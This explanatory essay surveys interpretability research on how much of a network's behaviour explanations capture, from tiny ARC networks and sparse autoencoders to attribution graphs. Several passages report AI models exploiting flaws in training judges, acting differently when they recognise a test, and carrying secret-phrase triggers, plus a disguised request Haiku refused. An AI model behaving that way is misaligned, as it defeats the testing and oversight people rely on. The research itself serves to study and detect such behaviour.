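Matching sampling is a practical standard, but an explanation could meet it and still miss things. The center defines full understanding using surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a network's behavior remains to someone who has the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip.

The center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Someone with no explanation would expect each output to be TRUE or FALSE with equal probability, so the result carries 256 bits of surprise. An explanation lowers this figure but adds one bit of surprise for each yes-or-no fact about the circuit that it relies on.

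| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

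The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the other half, so an OR of the two is always TRUE. Under this definition, an explanation is complete when its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to choose the network, and we should not expect to find a better one after that.

In the third row, fifteen more facts about the circuit reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit, even though they were most of what the complete explanation needed. So a partial account can be largely correct and still predict almost nothing until someone finds the remaining piece.

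### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, describes a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that people can use to test their methods. It looks closely at three that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of random numbers from a normal distribution. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

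The smallest of the three has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to say which is smaller. Its answer depends on the sign of

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the larger coefficient is the one that makes the answer right throughout. In the other two, the answer is always right only if the coefficients are equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. This leaves a thin sliver of inputs on which the network is wrong, about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000.

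That is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The center estimates the total surprise at about 40 bits and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many regions to check one by one, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate roughly matched sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network.

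The third network has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. A third stores how far the latest number falls below the maximum, and the last two store the same gap with one earlier number left out. Leaving numbers out helps because when the largest number is missing, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. The researchers built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions, using 22 hidden neurons, and it is right 99% of the time.

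They still couldn't produce a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers have not matched most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network. Their descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. The center would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

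Random sampling is hard to beat here because it takes so little computation. A thousand random sequences give the network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The account of five neurons may be entirely correct, but the accuracy also depends on the other 11, which could fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. The handmade network doesn't help estimate the trained network's accuracy either, because it shows how a network could do the task and makes about a fifth as many errors.

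For a claim about an average failure rate, then, a partial account is a poor substitute for even a short test. Partial accounts can still be useful for other claims. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would cause errors in GPT-2 small, though they couldn't calculate how many. GPT-2 small has nearly 290,000 times as many weights as the network on which the center's researchers failed, so calculating its failure rate from its mechanism is still far off.

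The center posed the 432-weight network as a public challenge. To prevent someone from winning with a lucky guess, it suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many of the resulting networks. In the comments, Keane sorted the neurons into types, such as comparators and "bridge neurons", and said he did not fully understand the network. He later recorded which neurons are active at each step, which let him combine all the steps into one linear operation. He found that the hidden state moves in a spiral and that the network converts the state's angle into a position. These findings describe the mechanism, but the challenge is to estimate the network's accuracy with no more error than sampling gives for the same amount of computation.

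### Wide random networks

The center has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights over normally distributed random inputs. They calculated each estimate from the network's weights, without running the network on any input.

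Someone who knows a neuron's weights and the distribution of its inputs can sometimes calculate its average output exactly, without sampling. For example, a hypothetical neuron receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, and replaces negative values with zero. The sum has a normal distribution with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate of that average from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

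After the first layer, the values are no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues track the difference with cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to some maximum order K.

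The algorithm's performance depended heavily on small details. Cumulants that repeat a neuron are much larger than those whose neurons are all different, so they need more exact treatment. When the researchers removed this treatment and one other correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the algorithm did worse than sampling at large widths.

The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a squared error of at most about 1/n², where n is the width, their best algorithm needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach a given error. The proof covers only a certain class of activation functions, which excludes the ReLU used in most of their experiments. They tested widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and got the true averages from about 17 billion sampled runs per network.

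At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to lose to sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to

(L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers. On this formula, doubling the depth multiplies the bound eightfold when K is 3, and doubling the width divides it by eight.

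The algorithm did particularly well on rare events. The researchers changed the last step of the network so that it reported whether a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often this happened. Using about as much compute as 5,700 sampled runs, the algorithm had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million. If a tester ran the network 5,700 times and saw no such event, the 3/n rule would show only that its probability was below about 0.05%.

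These comparisons count arithmetic operations. On a real computer, the algorithms often take longer than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

The larger limitation is that the weights were random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction; the effect of each training step still has to be worked out. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders would miss them. The center hopes that extra "advice", updated at each training step, could identify which ones to track, which would amount to explaining what training had added.

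Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimizing their estimate of its error. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the method may have been less efficient because its guarantees don't hold for partly trained networks.

### Rare outputs of small language models

In an earlier study of trained language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the structural methods came second. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated eight kinds of input by drawing each token independently, for example from Spanish text or Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one.

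For each model and kind of input, the researchers chose 256 tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. In that many runs of plain sampling, a given token would usually not appear at all.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for having searched. Suppose a certain kind of input makes up one in a million inputs, but the search draws it 10% of the time. Among 1,000 draws, about 100 are of this kind, and suppose that 50 of them produce the token. Each of the 50 counts for only 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵ of an ordinary draw, so the estimated probability is

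50 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values or its logits. The better one records the activations just before the output on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 of each, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The center's example with three conditions relies on the same kind of assumption. This method also begins with sampled runs, so it is only partly deductive.

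Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods, so looking for examples of the behavior was more useful than this rather crude use of the model's internals. The better extrapolation method clearly beat the best constant guess, which represented plain sampling, and the simpler one barely beat it.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because search-based methods work only if the search finds an input that produces the output. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. No search could find an input that gives a particular code, so these methods would estimate its probability as zero. But someone who understands that the output is effectively random can say that each code has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. A search would have the same difficulty with a language model that misbehaves only when it sees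 a long secret phrase, although estimating the probability would then depend on knowing about the phrase.

### A contest between formulas and sampling

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed budget of operations. Contestants may use any method. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the center strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

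In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. For the second phase, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that formula-based methods would be more competitive. This lowered L/n, the ratio of depth to width in the conjectured error bound, from 1/8 to 1/64. Submissions for the second phase close on 17 October 2026.

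*Predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, reviews the methods that others published after the first phase. His formula-based entry came 133rd of 311. He reports that one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value, which was possible because the team had made the test networks. Even this version would have finished only about fifth. His own measurements suggest that formulas and sampling perform equally well at about 24 layers for networks 64 wide and beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 wide. The first phase's networks fell almost exactly on that boundary. Contestants had reasons to keep their best methods private, so his review may not be representative.

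Many of the successful samplers also used knowledge of the networks. Some identified which neurons almost always or almost never fire, then concentrated their computation on the uncertain ones. One team found that neurons that fire only one time in a thousand matter so much to later layers that cutting slightly too many of them doubled the error. So even when the target is an average, a partial account can increase the error by leaving out parts that look idle.

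In the second phase, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a contestant's write-up from August, reports a blend of three parts formula to one part sampling that scored about 25% better than its baseline. If the two methods' errors are independent and sampling has three times the squared error of the formula, this blend's squared error is 25% lower than the formula's. Nanda hopes for the same benefit from combining interpretability with behavioral tests, since their mistakes may not overlap. In this contest, contestants can measure the overlap because they know the right answers.

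### From rare events to new inputs

All of these estimates are for a stated distribution of inputs, such as random normal numbers or independently drawn tokens, but real requests have no such formula. The center points out that a generative model can turn random numbers into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, and that an algorithm could analyze the generator and the network together. The estimate would then apply to the pictures the generator makes.

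Anyone who can specify a distribution in this way can usually sample from it too, so a mechanistic estimate gives no special access to new kinds of input. It may do better than sampling on rare events, which may stop being rare when the inputs change. Suppose a failure has probability two in a million, and no input becomes more than 1,000 times as frequent. The failure rate in the new population is then at most 0.2%. A tester who saw no failures in 5,700 runs on the original inputs could show only that the new rate is below 53%.

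For a model that might behave well only when it recognizes a test, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. An algorithm would then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs from that distribution. The estimate would have to be extremely small to be reassuring, because a dangerous input that is very rare in the distribution could be common in use.

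Someone also has to define a catastrophe in a way that a program can check. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model "writes buggy code" if another language model, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its reply with "YES". A sufficiently capable model might fool such a judge, and an accurate estimate of how often the judge answers "YES" would not reveal this.

People may be unable to read the explanation behind such an estimate, and the center doesn't require the estimation algorithm to verify it. A mistaken explanation could therefore produce a low estimate for a dangerous network, whereas a mistaken account in the proofs by Gross and colleagues could only lower the guarantee. The center responds that, under "train and explain", the procedure that produces the explanations would be guaranteed to be accurate on average over the randomness of training. That would be more reassuring about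 the procedure in general than about a particular network with an unusual fault.

So far the researchers have checked their estimates against very large numbers of sampled runs, about 17 billion for the random networks. This works for events with probabilities down to roughly one in a billion. Nobody could check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ this way, so confidence in it would have to come from a theorem or from the method's record on events common enough to sample.

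## How much of a large language model remains unexplained

The Alignment Research Center's researchers examined a 432-weight network neuron by neuron and still couldn't estimate its accuracy. Researchers can't study a language model with billions of weights this way, because superposition spreads each feature over many neurons. They instead train a second network to pick out the features, and they can measure what that network fails to reproduce. Published figures for the unexplained share range from about 2% to more than 90%, mostly because they measure different things.

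### Sparse autoencoders and their error

The sparse autoencoder works on one layer of the language model at a time:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at the chosen layer.
2. The encoder computes a score for every feature on its list, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero: z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b)).
3. The decoder adds up the directions that belong to the kept features, each multiplied by its score: x̂ = W_dec · z + b.
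4. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible on average.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this version on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on activations from 40 billion tokens.

The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. In an invented layer with activations 2, 1 and 0.5, an autoencoder with features for only the first two numbers would give the reconstruction 2, 1, 0. The error is only 4.8% of the squared size of the activations (0.25 out of 5.25), but if the next layer uses only the third number, the reconstruction has removed all the information that layer uses.

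A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that an autoencoder has explained a model's activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, which would explain nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends separating three results: how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, whether it recovers a known set of features, and whether the model behaves the same way when it runs on the reconstructions.

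### How 98% can be a poor score

To test behavior, researchers replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction, let the model finish its computation and measure its loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered,

(L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

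where L_zero is the loss when all the activations at that layer are zero. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) still reports this score among its main measures.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reconstruct GPT-4's activations at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a measure of how much of the model's predictive performance the reconstruction preserves. But when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

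Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give figures that show how both numbers can be right. They studied a small language model that had a loss of 2.71 on validation text. A version that they rebuilt from simpler parts had a loss of 2.84. They don't report a loss for zeroed activations, but a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would score about 10.8. With that as the zero point, the rebuilt version recovers

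(10.8 − 2.84) / (10.8 − 2.71) = 98.4%

of the loss. But the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its pretraining. The last 0.13 took nearly three quarters of the compute, because a language model makes most of its progress early.

Gao and colleagues criticize the usual score for a related reason. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a bad reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their own measure has a weakness too, because two models with the same average loss may be good at different things. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 may have kept some skills it learned late and lost others it learned early, and the average doesn't show which skills it kept.

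### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is not random noise, which researchers could reasonably ignore. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, using models with two to nine billion weights. They fitted a linear formula on 150,000 of these to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activations, and tested it on the rest.

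The formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error for most of the autoencoders tested. It predicted the error itself less well, accounting for 15% to 72% of the variation. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones. So at least part of the error comes from structure in the model that the autoencoders consistently fail to capture.

The part of the error that the formula can't predict seems harder to remove. At a fixed number of active features, it stayed about the same in middle layers while the autoencoders' lists of features grew by orders of magnitude. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on this part alone, it reconstructed poorly and its features were less interpretable than those of one trained on the predictable part. The unpredictable part still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. This is consistent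 with an earlier result from Gao and colleagues, whose formula for how the error shrinks as autoencoders grow fitted much better when it included an amount that never goes away.

A developer relying on a partial account could estimate the size of its error from the activations and flag the tokens where the account is weakest. But Engels and colleagues tested their formula on more text of the same kind, so it might not give a reliable warning on a new kind of input.

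### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one feature to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) describes Anthropic's method for tracing those steps. The method uses transcoders, which imitate what an MLP does. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

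The method works on one prompt at a time:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, which gives a replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. Each difference becomes an error node.
3. Fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The output now matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes fill every gap.
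4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight a_s · w, where a_s is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
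6. Test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

Suppose a feature for "Texas" receives 3 units of input from a feature for "Dallas", 0.5 from a feature for "state" and 1.5 from error nodes. The graph then accounts for 70% of the "Texas" feature's input. The other 30% can't be traced further back because nothing leads into an error node.

In one of the clearest successes, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, but those for saying a capital barely changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features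 with "California" features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a shortcut that skips the intermediate step, so the two-step reasoning was only part of the mechanism.

### How much a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs and ran it without error nodes, its top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions.

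*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) defines two scores for attribution graphs. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. Replacement is the share of the paths from input to output that run entirely through features.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, they explain only about half of a three-step path (0.8³ = 0.51). Ordinary transcoders tend to need longer paths to describe the same computation, so more error accumulates.

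The full graphs are far too large to read. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph down by different amounts and counted everything they removed as unexplained.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the papers are even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a math problem as one.

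Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate therefore does not mean that they explained a quarter of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also call the published cases a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can find.

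### What the scores leave out

The completeness score reflects only gaps that appear as error nodes, so it misses the gap created by holding attention patterns fixed. An attribution graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head attended to the first token.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because a feature for correct answers was active on option B. The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, which is the interesting part. Even without any error nodes, it would be of little use for predicting which questions the model gets wrong.

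The graph also leaves out inactive features. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppression by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an invented one, so they had to guess where to look.

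Researchers can also mislabel a feature without lowering any score. Addition is one of the few tasks on which they can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had misread several features when they had only example texts to go on. One feature that seemed to represent "the sum ends in 5" responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. Labels are probably worse for something like the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

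### Unfamiliar inputs

These figures come mostly from ordinary text, and the unexplained share can be much larger elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but when they tried to trace the refusal, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't find out what had caused it. They think this may be unsurprising, because the prompt is unlike the text the transcoder learned from.

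This is a single prompt, but it's the kind a developer would most want explained. The safeguard worked on an unusual input, but the explanation of it failed. Ameisen and colleagues add that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's, and could then be badly wrong on other inputs.

Der and colleagues report similar evidence. They trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights. One reconstructed the activations at single tokens, and another reconstructed their average over a whole conversation turn. The errors below are fractions of the activations' squared size, so an autoencoder that always output zero would have an error of 1.

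| Trained on | Error on single tokens | Error on turn averages |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Turn averages | 1.799 | 0.097 |

Each did far worse on the kind of data it hadn't seen, and the second did worse on single tokens than if it had output nothing. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the researchers computed the turn averages themselves, and the model never passes them from one layer to the next.

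Der and colleagues also built graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. In 36,000 tests, they nudged one feature and compared the effect on another with the graph's prediction. The predicted direction was almost always right. But as conversations grew longer, the predicted sizes matched the real effects less well, while the completeness and replacement scores rose. Someone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the graphs were improving. Der and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the rising scores but haven't tested them.

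The explanation a graph gives can also depend on which features it uses. In one 14-turn conversation, the model first refused a request, then complied, then repeated itself senselessly. A graph built from turn averages traced the repetition to features for attempts to override safety rules. A graph built from single-token features traced it to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which made no sense as causes. Der and colleagues assembled the turn-average graph by hand for this one conversation, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

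Features can be too narrow for an explanation of one prompt to apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Larger transcoders had narrower features, so reducing the error by using a larger transcoder can make each explanation apply to fewer inputs.

### Taking the weights apart

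Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid some of these problems by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. Their model has four layers and 67 million weights, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called parts, plus one matrix for whatever the parts miss. A helper network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favors decompositions in which few parts are important for any one token, and in which the model's output changes little when the researchers ablate the unimportant parts in any combination.

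The table shows how well the model predicts text without the leftover matrices, when different sets of parts remain.

| What remains | Loss | Share of pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

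The 82% figure shows that the parts nearly add up to the model, but it requires every part to stay switched on, so it doesn't measure understanding. An explanation of a particular output has to pick out the parts that matter, and with only those switched on, the figure is between 8% and 12%. That is close to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, although they replaced only one layer of a much larger model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such comparisons assume both models used their compute about equally well.

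They also searched for the ablations that would do the most damage, changing only parts that the helper network had rated less than fully important. If these parts didn't matter, no choice of ablation would have much effect. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is clearly not robust to such long searches, but that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. A long search may well find combinations that no real input would produce, but someone who needs a guarantee can't tell those from the combinations that an unusual input could produce.

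Decomposing the weights has an advantage. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method between half and four times the usual number of parts, it always used 6,500 to 7,000, so the parts did not get narrower as the limit rose. The researchers could also rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. But the helper network learns from ordinary text which parts matter. A mechanism that was never active on that text could sit in the leftover matrix without worsening the results of any of these tests.

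### Models built to be interpretable

Developers can also try to shrink the unexplained part while they train a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Its developers listed more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognize, then used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. An extra module just before the output makes the model express its internal state as a combination of these concepts.

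No fixed list of concepts covers everything, so this kind of design also has an "unknown" channel for the remaining information. The score, or logit, of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the listed concepts and the unknown channel. For example, a logit of 5 might consist of 3 from a concept for legal writing, 1 from a concept for formal tone and 1 from the unknown channel. The unknown channel works like an error node, except that training can push the model to use it less.

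Madsen and colleagues report that the extra module takes up 4% of the model's weights and reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Across models spanning a thousandfold range of compute, larger ones predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unknown channel. The model's developer made these measurements.

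The module comes after the rest of the network, which limits what it can explain. A user can see that the concept for legal writing added 3 to a logit, but not how the earlier layers, which are an ordinary transformer, identified the text as legal writing. On an unfamiliar input, the sum will still be exact, but the concept values in it may be wrong.

### What partial accounts have achieved in use

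Developers already use these tools on models they mostly don't understand, so we can also judge the tools by their results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a common test, the auditing game. Researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and ask an auditor to uncover it. A tool is useful if auditors do better with it than without it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the automatic judges that score models during training. Four teams then tried to identify the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

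This fits the claim that internal access helps, but it's weak evidence. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, which may have helped them more than the weights did.

*Would this change your answer?* adds that results in these games can vary significantly with how researchers train the quirk into the model, and that it's unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behavior that arises naturally. Narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces inside a model than ordinary training does. Researchers in these games also know that there is a quirk, so they can count the misses, but auditors who find nothing in a deployed model can't tell whether it has no problem or has one in the part they can't read.

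Another use is to catch individual mistakes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* builds an attribution graph for each step in a model's written reasoning, trains a classifier on the structure of the graphs, and reports that this structure is highly predictive of errors. The classifier doesn't use the features' meanings, so it can work even where the features are mislabeled. But it needs examples of right and wrong steps, and the signs of error it learns may not carry over to a different kind of problem.

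Ordinary probes have the same weakness, and classifiers built on an autoencoder's features were mostly no more reliable in Google DeepMind's tests. Reconstruction error may be one reason, because a classifier that uses only the features has no access to anything the autoencoder failed to reproduce. In the invented layer with activations 2, 1 and 0.5, only an ordinary probe could use the third number.

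Developers also report internal evidence in system cards, which describe the safety testing of new models. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behavior rose to about 8% once Anthropic's researchers had subtracted the model's representation of being in a test. That 8% is hard to convert into a failure rate for real use. Suppose the model misbehaves only on inputs it believes are real, and the subtraction makes it mistake a share s of the tests for real use. The rate on real inputs is then 8% divided by s, which is 8% if the subtraction removed all recognition of tests, 16% if it removed half and 80% if it removed a tenth. The value of s depends on whether the model has other ways to recognize a test, and those would be in the part of the model that nobody has described.

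Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that the subtraction itself may have caused some of the misbehavior, and an attribution graph probably couldn't settle whether it did. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of changing a feature reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

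## How complete an account must be for each kind of claim

Researchers can explain only part of a large language model, and they explain less of it on unfamiliar inputs. A partial account is enough to support some claims about reliability but not others. The table shows how complete an account must be for each of four kinds of claim, starting with the narrowest.

| Claim | What researchers have to show | What they can leave unexplained |
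|---|---|---|
| One named change to the input won't affect the answer | The mechanism ignores the changed feature, and nothing else that affects the answer responds to it | Any part that doesn't respond to that feature |
| One new answer is right | The usual mechanism produced it, and that mechanism works on inputs like this one | How the mechanism works, and most of the rest of the network |
| The failure rate in a stated new population is below some figure | How often the network departs from the account in that population | Any part whose effect there they can bound or estimate |
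| No input brings out a certain behavior | The account covers every mechanism that could produce it | Only parts that can't contribute to the behavior |

### One named change to the input

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) studies a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula joins ten clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. The network got 99.76% of test formulas right. Swapping the two halves of a clause never changes the correct answer, so a user might want to know that it never changes the network's answer either.

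Palumbo and colleagues concluded from the attention patterns that the network's first layer combines the two halves of each clause into one representation, and that the second layer evaluates the formula under different choices of true and false. They checked the first layer by matching its output against a list of typical clause representations. This method recovered every clause in all 80,000 test formulas when they ignored the order of the halves, but failed on about 85% of formulas when they required the right order.

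The first layer keeps some information about order. This matching got the order right for all ten clauses in about 15% of formulas, whereas random guessing would do so in only one formula in 1,024. If mistakes on different clauses are independent, the matching is right on roughly 83% of clauses. The user's claim therefore depends on what the second layer does with this information. Palumbo and colleagues found that the second layer's behavior doesn't vary significantly with order, which is good evidence but doesn't show that a swap never matters.

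Researchers can sometimes show, without understanding the rest of the network, that nothing else in it responds to a change. They can run both versions of an input and look for a layer where all the activations match. Later layers then receive identical numbers, so they can't respond to the change. But for any pair they can run, it's simpler to compare the answers. An account is more useful when there are too many versions to run, and here each formula has up to 1,024 orderings. The account also has to cover that particular change.

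### One new answer

To trust a single answer, it may be enough to know that it came from the same mechanism that has produced good answers before. Huang and colleagues checked this with counterfactual simulation, but they first had to know what the mechanism computes. Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require that knowledge. A detector might recognize that an output arose in the usual way even if nobody can describe that way, much as a driver can hear that an engine sounds wrong without knowing what its parts do.

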